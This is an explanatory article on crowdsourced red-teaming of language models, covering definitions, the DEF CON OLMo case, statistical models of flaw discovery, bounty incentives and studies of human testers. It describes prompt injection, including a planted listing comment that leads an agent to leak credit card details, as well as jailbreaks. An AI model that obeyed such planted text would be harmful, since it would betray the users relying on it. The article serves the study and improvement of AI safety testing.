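# Can the public help AI developers find flaws in their models? Crowdsourced red-teaming and its limits

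## What crowdsourced red-teaming is and what it assumes

Crowdsourced red-teaming means inviting many people from outside an AI company to look for failures in its models, through an open call, prize or bounty. At the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2024, for instance, a participant showed that OLMo, a language model built by the Allen Institute for AI, freely gave legal advice, some of it wrong and some invented. The institute then changed the model's documentation to exclude that use (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, *To Err is AI*, 2024).

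Developers who issue such invitations assume that outsiders know or will find things that their own staff do not. They have decent grounds for this. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that most red teamers employed by companies have little grounding in languages, history, law or ethics. Developers also cannot foresee every setting in which people will use a general-purpose model, and Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, add that outsiders bring independence and speed. However, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes broad support for large public testing programmes but few attempts to run one. Even when outsiders do find failures, the developer may not learn anything from them.

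### The vocabulary

Red-teaming an AI system means deliberately trying to make it fail in order to find its weaknesses. For example, a tester might show a medical chatbot a prescription with a misplaced decimal point to see whether it flags the error. The name comes from war games, in which a red team plays the enemy, and was used in computer security before AI. The US standards agency NIST describes AI red-teaming as a structured exercise, often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with the developer. But usage varies. One practitioner in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) took the term to mean using one language model to attack another.

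Red-teaming is crowdsourced when many testers from outside the developer answer an open call, a prize or a bounty. The DEF CON event fits this definition. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes red-teaming that mostly does not, because OpenAI chooses domain experts to suit each campaign. Results from chosen experts are therefore evidence about outside testers, but only weak evidence about crowds.

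A flaw is any condition or behaviour of an AI system that breaks a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other harm. This definition follows Longpre and colleagues, who drew it from earlier publications and used it in a survey of the forms people use to report flaws. A system can have a flaw even if nobody has attacked it or been harmed by it. For example, a tutoring program that marks correct answers wrong when the pupil writes in dialect has a flaw, even if its maker never published a rule about dialect. A flaw that does real harm leads to an incident, such as lawyers filing court papers that cite cases a chatbot made up.

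Because language models are probabilistic, one bad answer proves little. OLMo's developer stated that the model would refuse at least 95 percent of toxic questions about members of minority groups, according to *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, which the participant in the opening case wrote for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The model could answer a single such question without contradicting that statement. Answering half the questions of a particular type would contradict it and would be a systematic flaw, meaning a failure shown to recur across many inputs.

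A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce something its safeguards are meant to block, such as a drug recipe from a chatbot whose maker forbids them. In a prompt injection, the victim is the user. Instructions hidden in material the model reads divert it from what the user asked. OpenAI's *Prompt injections* gives the example of a person who asks an AI to research a holiday. A stranger has planted a comment on a listing that tricks the AI into recommending the wrong place or giving away credit card details. The danger is greater with agents, which are models that act through tools such as a browser or an email account.

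The remaining terms describe how testers and developers work together. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for reports of flaws that meet published rules, a practice AI companies adopted from software security. A company might pay for any method that extracts private data from its assistant, but not for a rude joke. Black-box access means a tester can send inputs to a model and read its outputs, but can't see its weights, its training data or the filters around it. Anyone who uses a public chatbot has this kind of access. Triage is the sorting of incoming reports into valid, duplicate, out of scope and urgent. If forty people report the same jailbreak, triage should group their reports so that engineers receive them as a single problem.

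### Four groups called "the public"

NIST separates red-teaming by general users from red-teaming by specialists. The distinction is useful, but "the public" includes at least four groups, and there is little reason to expect them to find the same flaws.

Ordinary users come across failures while doing something else, often in places where no tester thought of looking. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) recounts the case of a product team that spent many months on gender and racial bias in its image-captioning system. The team learned only after release that the system was labelling mosques and synagogues as "churches", an error that someone who worships in a mosque can recognise without technical knowledge.

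Paid crowdworkers, like ordinary users, are mostly not experts. But they carry out tasks that somebody else designed, usually alone and outside their normal use of technology, and Shen and colleagues point out that they do not necessarily resemble the people who use the system. In exchange, the organiser can control what gets tested, for example by assigning five hundred crowdworkers to probe a model behaviour that users seldom encounter.

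Some people attack models on purpose, as a hobby or a job. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 of them in the two months after ChatGPT's release, including security professionals, research scientists, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Most attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun, though many also worried about what the technology might do, and some wanted work or an online audience. The researchers began with the most active posters and asked each for further names, so their findings describe people who publish their attacks and probably tell us little about those who don't. The practitioners interviewed later for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* gave some reasons that were more institutional, such as filling technical gaps or checking models against the European Union's AI Act, and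 several had become interested at a competition.

The fourth group has special knowledge of a language, a profession or a disability. A pharmacist can spot a dose that is wrong but plausible, and a blind user can tell whether a description of a photograph leaves out what a blind person needs to know. OpenAI drew on this group when it asked scientists to judge how well its o1 models developed biological experiment protocols. The groups overlap. The DEF CON participant got the legal example from a news story about a lawyer who had relied on ChatGPT, and concluded afterwards that a developer needs a panel of lawyers to test legal advice properly.

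### The assumption as a chain

For an outsider's work to improve a model, six things have to happen.

1. The outsider meets a failure or provokes one.
2. The outsider recognises it as a failure.
3. The outsider has a reason to report it.
4. The report reaches the right channel.
5. The report tells the developer something new.
6. The developer acts on it.

All six must hold for a failure to be repaired. If, hypothetically, each held 80% of the time, independently of the others, only about a quarter of failures would be repaired (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26).

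Shen and colleagues offer a comparable scheme for audits by users, with four stages: somebody starts an audit, others become aware of the problem, people form and test hypotheses about it, and ideally a remedy follows. Their scheme shows that a group can recognise a failure together, which the chain above doesn't show. When Twitter's image-cropping program seemed to favour white faces, users posted evidence and counter-evidence until a pattern emerged. The four stages understandably leave out novelty, since users who want a harm to stop have no reason to care whether the company already knew about it. But we need to consider novelty to judge whether the public helps developers find flaws.

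Limited access makes it harder to provoke failures, trace their causes and know whether a report is new. The DEF CON organisers had connected OLMo to its safety filter in a more permissive way than the developer's staff expected, which made jailbreaks easier. Participants could not see this, so they could show that harmful answers came out but not which component was at fault. Outsiders normally cannot see a developer's list of known problems either, so they will submit duplicates in good faith. People who get a model only after its release are testing something that users already have.

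Expertise affects where people look and, probably more often, whether they recognise what they have found. An invented statute looks much like a real one to a reader without legal training. Ahmad and colleagues expect this difficulty to grow, because more capable models produce answers that take more knowledge to judge. The people who receive reports also need expertise. According to CSET's account, the organisers at DEF CON required submissions in English on the second day because the judges had trouble grading other languages. Such a rule is understandable, but it excludes knowledge that might be a developer's reason for recruiting a crowd.

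Incentives affect the remaining links. Someone who attacks a model for fun may not want to do the work of writing a careful report once the model fails. Most of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed kept no orderly record of their attacks. A screenshot posted on social media reaches an audience at once, whereas a developer may have two or three separate email addresses for different kinds of report. Longpre and colleagues connect this confusion with the number of jailbreaks that people post online instead of reporting. Developers read those posts too, so a posted jailbreak can still reach them. A bounty gives people a reason to use the official channel, but it also steers them towards whatever its rules reward.

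Developers may have reasons not to fix a flaw, because a repair takes staff time and a stricter safeguard may annoy honest users. Some companies may want to fix flaws but be unable to. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reality Check* that many organisations lack the skills to turn user reviews and other feedback into changes to a product.

### Successful attacks and new information

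*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* identifies the main aim of red-teaming as coverage, a view of the whole range of harms that a system could do. Organisers like to announce how many attacks succeeded, but that number does not measure coverage. If a thousand successful jailbreaks all exploit the same weakness, the developer has learned about at most one weakness, and may have learned nothing if it already knew about that one.

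Red-teaming also doesn't measure how often failures occur. That requires at least an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed, and the rate means little unless it is clear whether an attempt is one message, one conversation or one afternoon's work. A model that fails in 300 of 400 attempts is very different from one that fails in 300 of 40,000. Even a well-defined rate applies to people who are trying to cause failures. Schwartz and colleagues therefore treat red-teaming as a way to identify failures, and field tests as the way to determine to what extent those failures occur in regular use.

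Repeated attacks on a known weakness can still be useful if they tell the developer something it didn't already believe, such as that a repair did not hold or that amateurs can do what it thought only specialists could. The DEF CON judges applied a similar requirement. Their most common reason for rejecting a report was that it demonstrated a known type of failure only once and did not establish a systematic flaw, although many of those attacks had presumably worked.

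To show that a developer learned something, a study would first have to establish what the developer already knew. The best evidence would be a dated record of internal test results, open problems and earlier reports that the developer completes before any outsider begins testing, because people can misremember what they knew once they have seen a finding. The study would also need a rule for deciding when two reports describe the same flaw, since very different inputs can expose one weakness. It would then have to show a later change, such as a new filter, another round of training, a new test, a postponed release or an added sentence in the documentation. Finally, it should give some reason to believe that the report caused the change, because developers update their models constantly and an update made for other reasons can also remove a failure.

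Outsiders can rarely carry out such a study. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) acknowledged that its case studies relied on what companies had chosen to disclose. The developer knows which problems it had already found, but it has incentives to answer either way. Crediting outsiders makes a company look open, while telling them that the problem was already known can save it a bounty.

OpenAI's own examples meet half of the requirement. External testers found a class of inputs that got past the defences against sexually explicit images in DALL-E, its image generator, and the company strengthened those defences before deployment. Testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked, and their data helped OpenAI build safeguards and tests against this. Ahmad and colleagues say what changed in both cases, but the reader has to take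 the company's word that the findings were new to it.

A participant at DEF CON showed, with twenty different prompts and statistics on earlier ones, that OLMo readily gave legal advice and that the document handed to its testers did not exclude this use. It was already known that language models give bad legal advice and that OLMo was unsuitable for the purpose. Stories of lawyers misled by chatbots had circulated for a year, and the Allen Institute had disclaimed legal advice in other documentation, which the participants did not receive. The institute corrected the document, which may make careful users think twice but does not by itself stop the model from answering.

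## Theory: when many testers find more than a few, and when they stop looking

The argument for inviting a crowd to look for flaws is older than language models. In the 1990s the programmer Eric Raymond tried to explain why Linux, an operating system that volunteers built over the internet, had so few bugs. His answer, in *Release Early, Release Often*, became a slogan: "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." More precisely, he claimed that if enough people test a program and work on its code, someone will soon pin down almost any problem and someone, not necessarily the same person, will see how to fix it. Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, told Raymond that one person often finds a problem and another understands it, and that finding it is harder.

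Raymond thought that who the testers were mattered as well as how many there were. Linux's contributors had chosen to take part, so most of them knew the software and cared about it, and they all used it differently. A bug that one tester would never encounter could be obvious to another with different habits or tools. He also thought duplicated effort hardly mattered, because Torvalds released corrected versions so quickly, at times more than once a day.

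Raymond's evidence was thin. He argued that a system as complex as Linux would have collapsed if he were wrong, but Linux could also have survived because a few maintainers were very good. The usual counterexample is Heartbleed, a serious security bug that remained for two years in a widely used encryption library whose code anybody could read. Jim Zemlin, who ran the Linux Foundation, said that in such cases people had not really been looking. A crowd's success therefore depends on how many of its members search for flaws and how likely those who search are to find one.

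### The discovery formula

Suppose each tester has a probability p of finding a certain flaw, independently of everyone else. Each tester then misses it with probability 1 − p, and all n of them miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one finds it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one tester in a thousand would find a flaw, 500 testers have about a 39% chance of finding it and 2,244 testers have about an 89% chance. Raymond's claim is most convincing for flaws like this, because each tester is unlikely to find the flaw but a large crowd usually will. The returns diminish, though, and another 2,244 testers would raise the chance only from 89% to 99%.

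If one tester in 100,000 would find the flaw, 2,244 testers have about a 2% chance of finding it, and even odds would take roughly 69,000. If each tester's chance of finding it, p, is zero, no crowd is large enough, because the probability that everyone misses it, (1 − p)ⁿ, is 1 for any number of testers n. For example, testers who can only type will not discover that a model imitates voices, and a crowd with no Amharic speakers will not notice a mistranslated dosage instruction in Amharic.

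Real testers differ from one another, so the calculation should multiply their separate chances of missing the flaw. For example, a medical chatbot might give a subtly wrong dose that ten pharmacists in the crowd would each spot with probability 0.1 and the other thousand members would never spot. The chance that somebody finds it is 65%. Recruiting ten more pharmacists raises that to 88%, while recruiting another thousand laypeople doesn't change it.

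### Testers who think alike

The formula doesn't hold when testers succeed and fail together. If all 2,244 people copied their jailbreaks from the same list on a forum, they would find little more than one person would.

Shared blind spots do similar damage and are harder to notice. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a flaw is in an area this crowd thinks to examine, where each tester has a 1 in 100 chance of finding it, and a 90% chance that it is somewhere none of them looks. The average tester still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it, but the crowd's chance falls from 89% to 10%, and recruiting more testers from the same pool will not raise it.

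The closest thing to a crowd of identical testers is a fuzzer running on many machines. A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program huge numbers of semi-random inputs and checks for crashes. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, ran two popular fuzzers on almost three hundred open-source programs and used the timings to calculate what more machines would have achieved. Twice the machines would find the same bugs in half the time. Finding new bugs in the same time would take far more machines, and each additional bug might require doubling the number again. They assumed that coordinating the machines adds no overhead, so the real number needed would be higher.

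The discovery formula helps explain this. If a program has one bug that an input exposes with probability 1/100, another with 1/1,000, another with 1/10,000 and so on, each tenfold increase in inputs is likely to expose roughly one more bug. People are not fuzzers, so Raymond's point about variety matters. A newcomer who thinks as the others do only adds to n, but one who thinks differently may have a decent chance of finding flaws for which everyone else's p is close to zero.

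Software security records suggest that outsiders bring some variety. Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, examined 25,358 valid security reports for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, and 6,066 for Firefox. Outsiders filed 48% of the Chromium reports and 30% of the Firefox reports. Their reports differed significantly from those of staff in severity, type of weakness and affected component. In Chromium, staff most often reported code that went outside the memory set aside for it, while outsiders most often reported code that used memory the program had already released. In Firefox, both groups most often reported the same type of weakness. The differences make it likely that outsiders complement staff, though they cannot show that staff would have missed any particular bug.

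### Estimating what remains unseen

A developer does not know p for flaws that nobody has found, so it cannot use the formula to decide when a crowd has done enough. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method that does not require p, and credited it to Alan Turing. Under the Good-Turing estimate, the chance that the next report describes a new flaw is roughly the number of singletons (flaws that appear in exactly one report) divided by the number of reports. If a developer has 200 reports and 60 singletons, the estimate is 60/200, or 0.30.

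This works because each report can be compared with the other 199. The 60 singletons describe flaws that no other report covers, so 30% of the reports were new relative to all the rest, and the next report should be new about as often. With only six singletons, the estimate would be 0.03, and the developer could reasonably conclude that this crowd had few new flaws left to report.

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, brought the method to fuzzing. He treated each distinct behaviour of a program as a species and each input as an animal caught in a survey. In his example, a fuzzer ran 63.6 million inputs through an image-processing library in 12 hours. 447 paths through the code had come up exactly once, which put the chance of a new path on the next input at about seven in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, 95 paths had come up exactly once, and the chance was below one in a million.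 The expected wait for a new path had grown from a minute and a half to about fifteen minutes, and Böhme suggests that a researcher should probably stop there.

The estimate does not give the number of flaws that remain. A 30% chance of something new could come from five unseen flaws or five thousand. To estimate that number, Böhme borrows another formula from ecology, which divides the square of the number of singletons by twice the number of flaws seen exactly twice. If 20 flaws had turned up twice in the example, about 90 would remain undiscovered (60² / (2 × 20)). Neither calculation accounts for how serious the flaws are.

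Two hundred reports are also a small sample. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a bound on the estimate's error that holds however common or rare the individual flaws are. With 200 reports, the bound puts the true chance within 0.36 of the estimate with 95% confidence, or between 0 and 0.66. With 10,000 reports, the margin shrinks to 0.05. The typical error is probably much smaller than this worst case, but 0.30 is still a rough estimate.

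Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, propose using the same ratio to decide whether software is ready for release. They call it conservative, and on average it does slightly overstate the risk, but any single estimate can easily be too low. In their simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 50 reports, it fell below the true value in 43% of runs. They stress that the data must record real encounters by users. A list with one entry per bug is useless here because every bug on it is a singleton.

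Bounties have trouble meeting that condition. Companies typically pay nothing for duplicates, so people who suspect that a flaw is already known have reason not to report it, and the estimate comes out too high. Bounty hunters also behave differently from ordinary users, so an estimate of 0.30 from a bounty applies to the next bounty report and is a poor guide to what the next customer will encounter. The estimate also can't cover flaws for which the crowd's p is zero. Böhme similarly notes that his statistics for fuzzers hold only for inputs the fuzzer can generate.

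### When searching stops being worthwhile

A tester who searches for money faces a gamble, and a simple model of it is

expected payoff = P(find) × P(first) × P(in scope) × reward − cost of time

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps have gone well. Take someone with a 5% chance of finding a flaw, a 50% chance of being the first to report it, and a 60% chance that the company accepts it as in scope. If the reward is $25,000, the expected income is 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.6 × $25,000 = $375. Someone who could otherwise earn $50 an hour should give up after seven and a half hours.

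In this invented example, a specialist with a 30% chance of finding the flaw would earn $2,250 on average from the same offer. If more competitors join and cut the chance of being first to 10%, the original tester would earn only $75 on average, so large crowds discourage individual testers from looking.

*Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023) combines this effect with the discovery formula. In its model, each invited person knows their own cost of searching and searches only if the expected prize covers it. If several people find the flaw, one chosen at random gets the whole prize. Each additional invitation lowers everybody's chance of winning, so people with higher costs drop out. As the crowd grows without limit, only those with the lowest costs still search.

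The crowd's success then depends on how low those costs are. In two examples, anyone who searches has a 50% chance of finding the flaw, and people's costs are spread evenly over a range as wide as the prize. The range starts at zero in one example and at a quarter of the prize in the other.

| People invited | Chance of success, lowest cost zero | Chance of success, lowest cost a quarter of the prize |
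|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78% | 48% |
| 100 | 99% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 99.99% | 79% |
| 2,000 | 99.99% | 79% |

In the right-hand column the chance never exceeds 79.7%, however many people the organiser invites, because on average only about three of them search. This limit disappears when people don't find searching a burden, and the hobbyists whom Inie and colleagues interviewed come close to that. Making testing more enjoyable, or less of a chore, may therefore help an organiser as much as raising the prize.

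Gersbach and colleagues also show that inviting more people can make success less likely. In an example where few people have low costs, the chance of success falls from 31.1% with two invitations to 29.2% with four, and then recovers. This problem is less serious than the ceiling, because the loss is small and disappears for flaws that are hard enough to find, which are the ones a developer most needs a crowd for.

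*Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (2024) models a possible remedy, in which the organiser plants bugs and offers separate prizes for finding them. People looking for planted bugs may also find real ones, so the extra prizes can make searching worthwhile for more people. The share of planted bugs that testers find would also give the organiser a rough estimate of p.

### Crowd size and rewards in software bounties

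Bounty programmes for ordinary software have run long enough to test some of this. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart et al., 2016) studied 35 programmes on HackerOne, a platform that hosts bounties for companies. The number of bugs found rose with the number of researchers to the power of 1.10, so twice as many researchers went with about 2.1 times as many bugs. But a large product attracts more researchers and also contains more bugs, so the figure does not show that crowds avoid diminishing returns, or what would happen if a company doubled the crowd working on its own product.

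The rate of discovery fell over time in proportion to 1/t^0.4, so a programme ten times as old received bugs at about 40% of the rate. A researcher's expected payoff also fell with each additional bug, and new programmes drew researchers away. The size of a crowd therefore depends partly on how many easy bugs are left, and a company whose testers leave should not assume that only money would bring them back.

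Atefi and colleagues found a compatible pattern in the browser data. When a second person independently reported the same bug, they tended to do so within days of the first report, though a long tail of rediscoveries came later. Atefi and colleagues infer that people find a limited pool of bugs quickly, while others may stay hidden for a long time. In the versions that ordinary people use, a second person reported only 8.6% of Chromium's bugs and 9.3% of Firefox's. Repairs lower these rates, because nobody can rediscover a bug in the current version once the developer has removed it. We therefore can't use the Good-Turing logic to infer from the many single finds that many bugs remained unseen.

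In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) used Google's internal records to study whether more money can offset falling payoffs. In July 2024 Google roughly tripled the top reward for bugs in its most sensitive systems. Over the next six months, the programme received about 37% more bugs per month than before, although statistical tests did not establish whether the new rewards caused the overall rise. Reports that Google's reviewers marked as exceptionally good increased much more steeply, from 1.5 to 4.7 a month. There was no significant change in Google programmes that kept their rewards the same.

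The number of newcomers per month hardly changed. The additional high-value bugs came from veterans who switched to more valuable targets and from a small group of unusually productive newcomers. Wang and colleagues suggest that most participants find bugs incidentally, while using Google's products or as a hobby, and barely respond to higher pay, whereas professionals do. The payoff model is consistent with this, since tripling a $25,000 reward is worth an extra $750 to the tester with a 5% chance of finding a flaw and an extra $4,500 to the specialist with a 30% chance. Higher rewards seem to have improved Google's crowd without enlarging it, which qualifies the more pessimistic reading of the HackerOne data.

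### The cost of reading reports

A crowd also takes up staff time, which grows with the number of reports, whether or not they contain anything new. Suppose a developer receives 1,000 reports, 2% of them are useful, and each takes half an hour to assess. Triage takes 500 hours and yields 20 useful reports, or one every 25 hours. If ten times as many reports arrive and still only 20 are useful, triage takes 5,000 hours, or 250 hours per useful report. That is about two and a half people working full time for a year.

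The assumption that most reports yield nothing useful is realistic. Wang and colleagues state that most reports to Google's programmes do not give a product team a bug to fix, and that poor AI-written reports greatly increased reviewers' workload in 2025.

Volume also causes delay. One reviewer can assess 80 reports in a 40-hour week, so 1,000 reports take about three months and 10,000 take more than two years. An urgent report may sit in the queue for much of that time. While the flaw remains unfixed, other people can find it, exploit it or submit duplicate reports.

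Screening saves review time but can discard useful reports. In the case of 10,000 reports, a three-minute check of each that removed 80% of the useless ones would cut the review time per useful report from 250 hours to about 75. If the check also rejected a quarter of the useful reports, that time would be about 100 hours, and reviewers would miss five flaws. Those five could well be the most unusual ones, since a hurried reviewer is most likely to reject what looks unfamiliar.

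For a flaw that one tester in a thousand would find, a second group of 2,244 testers adds about ten percentage points to the chance of discovery. If each of them files one report, reading those reports takes 1,122 hours. That may be worthwhile if the flaw could help somebody build a weapon, but not if it produces rude jokes. Duplicate reports are still useful because they show that a flaw is easy to find and the Good-Turing estimate depends on them, so a developer should count them before merging them.

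### Where language models differ from software

An ordinary program usually responds the same way to the same input, but a language model may refuse a request ninety-nine times and comply the hundredth. A tester who tries once and gets a refusal will probably move on, although a hundred attempts would have had a 63% chance of exposing a failure that occurs 1% of the time. The tester's p therefore depends on persistence as well as on thinking of the right input.

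The same uncertainty makes triage harder. If a reported input causes a failure 1% of the time, a developer who repeats it five times has a 95% chance of seeing no failure. The developer would need about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A script can send the inputs, but a person or another program still has to judge the answers, so the estimate of half an hour per report may be too low.

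The open range of possible inputs also complicates the statistics. Böhme could estimate that his fuzzer would eventually reach 5,408 paths in the image library, and that it had found 5,392 of them after a week. A model that accepts any text in any language, over conversations of varying length, has no comparable list of paths. Testers' interests also change. When a new style of jailbreak becomes popular, the next 200 reports no longer come from the same population as the last 200, so the Good-Turing estimate is no longer justified.

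Even counting flaws is difficult. The place where a program crashes identifies a software bug reasonably well, but nothing comparable identifies the weakness behind a jailbreak. Engineers who sort 200 reports by the wording of the attack might count 60 singletons, or categories with only one report. If they sorted the same reports by underlying weakness, they might count ten, and the estimated chance that the next report reveals something new would fall from 0.30 to 0.05 without any further testing.

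The other main difference is in repairs. Raymond expected somebody in the crowd to see the fix, and Linux's contributors could read the code and point to the faulty lines. People with black-box access to a language model cannot do this. The developer's own engineers can inspect the model, but its behaviour arises from billions of learned numbers, and they can seldom trace a failure to a few of them. Further training against a reported jailbreak may teach the model to refuse one wording while a paraphrase or a translation still works. It may also introduce new failures, so the number of flaws may not shrink as reports come in. After each substantial change, the developer needs people to attack the model again, using both the old attacks and variations on them, and must start a new count of singletons.

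## Experiments on who tests and what they are told

A tester's chance of finding a flaw depends on what the tester knows and what the organiser asks for. Several research teams have studied these effects by varying one or the other, or by observing testers closely. The two oldest studies in this section predate ChatGPT, and their testers attacked much weaker systems than today's.

### Paying people to find confident mistakes

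In *Beat the Machine* (2011), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost paid crowdworkers to find web pages that a classifier had misjudged. The classifier scored pages for hate speech so that companies could avoid advertising beside it. Less than 0.1% of web pages contained hate speech. If the classifier caught 95% of those, somebody checking pages at random would have to read about 20,000 to find one hateful page that it had passed as harmless. They would also find about 1,000 harmless pages that it had wrongly flagged.

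Checkers usually save time by focusing on pages where the classifier's confidence is low. They then miss the hateful pages that it confidently rates as harmless, which are the errors a company is least likely to hear about. Attenberg and colleagues wanted the crowd to find these pages.

The researchers needed several attempts to design the task. At first, workers earned one cent for every five web addresses they submitted and up to 50 cents for each page that the classifier had got wrong, once other people had checked it. The checks took between a few minutes and a few hours, so workers couldn't tell whether they were doing well. The researchers then showed workers the classifier's answer immediately. Workers began looking for the easier kind of error, harmless pages that the classifier flagged as hateful, and some submitted random pages and claimed that the classifier was wrong. The final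 version set a separate task for each kind of error and paid more when the classifier had been more confident in its wrong answer.

With this version, 27% of the pages that workers submitted exposed an error. Student interns who checked a random sample spread evenly across the classifier's confidence levels found errors in 9% of it. For a second classifier, which looked for adult content, the rates were over 25% for the workers and 16% for the students. About a quarter of the errors the crowd found were pages that the classifier had rated as harmless with 100% confidence, whereas most of the errors the students found were borderline cases.

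Attenberg and colleagues also tested whether the crowd had found systematic flaws or just oddities. They trained a new classifier on some of the crowd's finds and it did well on the rest, so the finds must have had something in common. But it did badly on the students' finds, and a classifier trained on those did badly on the crowd's, so the two methods had apparently uncovered different weaknesses.

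The percentages probably overstate the crowd's success, because workers saw the verdict before deciding whether to submit a page, and the pages they discarded weren't counted. The difference in the kind of error is more convincing. But the experiment relied on people agreeing about whether a page contained hate speech once they had read it, and later studies of language models could not rely on such agreement.

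### A large crowd that disagreed about harm

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave 324 American crowdworkers a much looser task. They asked the workers to make an AI assistant "behave badly" and suggested some topics, but did not define harm. At each turn the assistant offered two replies and the worker picked the more harmful one. After each conversation, workers rated their own success from 0 to 4. The workers made 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes with various safety measures, and by their own ratings about 35% of the attacks succeeded.

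Anthropic trained a model on the workers' choices between replies to score how harmful a reply is, and used the scores to make two of its four types of assistant safer. Even an attack that revealed nothing new could therefore help the developer, because it added an example to the training data.

About 50 of the workers, or 15%, made roughly 80% of the attacks. High output doesn't imply skill, which Ganguli and colleagues estimated separately. They found that some workers were much better than others at getting harmful replies. The pay scheme may explain some of the volume, because workers earned a fixed sum for every five conversations. Some wrote one insulting request and resubmitted it with a different group or letter of the alphabet, so the data must contain far fewer than 38,961 distinct ideas.

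The crowd also missed some kinds of attack. Ganguli and colleagues saw no attacks that asked for harmful programs, even though the models' training data included computer code. Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, found a class of successful attacks that was missing from the crowd's data. The researchers could have told workers that the models wrote code, but they kept the instructions loose to encourage creativity.

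The researchers had three reviewers rate a sample of 1,000 attacks to see whether people agreed on what counted as success. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, a statistic that is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. Kappa was 0.32 for the reviewers and the original attacker together, and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the five-point scale to success or failure. It rose to 0.55 when they left out the attackers' ratings. Even on a yes-or-no question, the reviewers quite often disagreed about whether an attack had worked.

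Since 2022, machines have taken over much of this work. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, of which 190 used automated attackers. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 research papers and found that only 13 used human annotators to judge results, while 39 used classifiers and 35 used another language model. According to *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI's automated attacker clearly outperformed human testers on one set of prompt-injection tasks, although people may still think of scenarios that it would not. Researchers who still rely on human testers have had more reason to ask what particular people can contribute.

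### Testers from the group affected

Having experienced a harm may help people test for it. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside the Seoul area. Many Koreans regard people from these universities as less able, and the prejudice affects hiring, friendship and marriage. Each participant had 45 minutes to get a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, to produce stereotypes about people like them. The researchers offered prompt templates as a starting point.

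The participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful, 16 unsuccessful and 14 ambiguous. They drew on their own experience for scenarios. A private tutor, for instance, based one on hearing that parents in a certain area would only hire students from prestigious universities. Experience also affected what participants counted as harmful. They consistently marked as harmful the replies that treated discrimination as a fact of life and advised the participant to overcome it by working harder, although an outsider might have found these encouraging.

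Participants found the work unpleasant and rated their effort at 8.4 out of 10 on average. Their distress and negative feelings rose by amounts that psychologists class as large. Afterwards they thought that others viewed their group less favourably, though their individual self-esteem did not change significantly. One participant said of the chatbot's answers that "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me". Five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support.

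This happened in a single short session. The researchers had screened out seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, and staff trained in counselling watched for distress. A company that ran such tests every week without those precautions could harm testers considerably more. Still, most participants were glad to have taken part, and 14 wanted more time.

Only members of the group took the test, so the study can't show that they find more than outsiders would with the same templates. The participants also judged their own attacks and chose which chatbot to attack, and the researchers had picked people who could describe being hurt by the stereotype.

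A comparison group of the same size might not have settled the question either. If 20 outsiders had also made 82 attempts and succeeded in half of them, the difference between their 50% and the participants' 63% would not have been statistically significant at the usual threshold. The findings on distress also lack a comparison, and reading abuse about any group for 45 minutes might upset people. Kim and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and the lack of a control group.

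In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) had already made such a comparison on a larger scale at Google DeepMind. They collected 8,360 conversations from 225 testers in the United States. When the task was to make a model produce hate speech or stereotypes about a particular race or gender, they assigned half of the attacks to members of that group and half to other people. Members got the model to break the rule they were targeting in 26% of attempts, and non-members in 29%. The figures for breaking any rule were 41% and 35%. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the study gives no good evidence that belonging to a group makes someone better at provoking prejudice against it.

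Belonging to the group did affect how people judged the results. Members said that the model had definitely or probably broken the rule in 45% of conversations, compared with 39% for non-members. (The article's main text gives 30% for non-members, but its tables give 38% or 39%.) Nearly all of the gap came from hate speech, where the figures were 50% and 41%. For stereotypes they were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Members more often objected to indirect references and to flattering stereotypes. Non-members more often objected when the model let a user's offensive remark pass, and seemed more willing to accept a disclaimer as enough.

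A higher rate of objections doesn't prove that members judged more accurately, because there was no independent answer to check their judgements against. Weidinger and colleagues argue that the people a remark targets have more authority to say whether it is hateful. That view is reasonable, but it rests on a decision about whose judgement should count, which no experiment could settle.

The two studies are compatible. Most Americans know the common stereotypes about race and gender, so a tester doesn't have to belong to a group to use them in testing a model. Insiders might have an advantage in testing for less widely known prejudices. Someone who had never heard that Koreans look down on regional universities would not think to test for that prejudice.

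### What the organiser asks for

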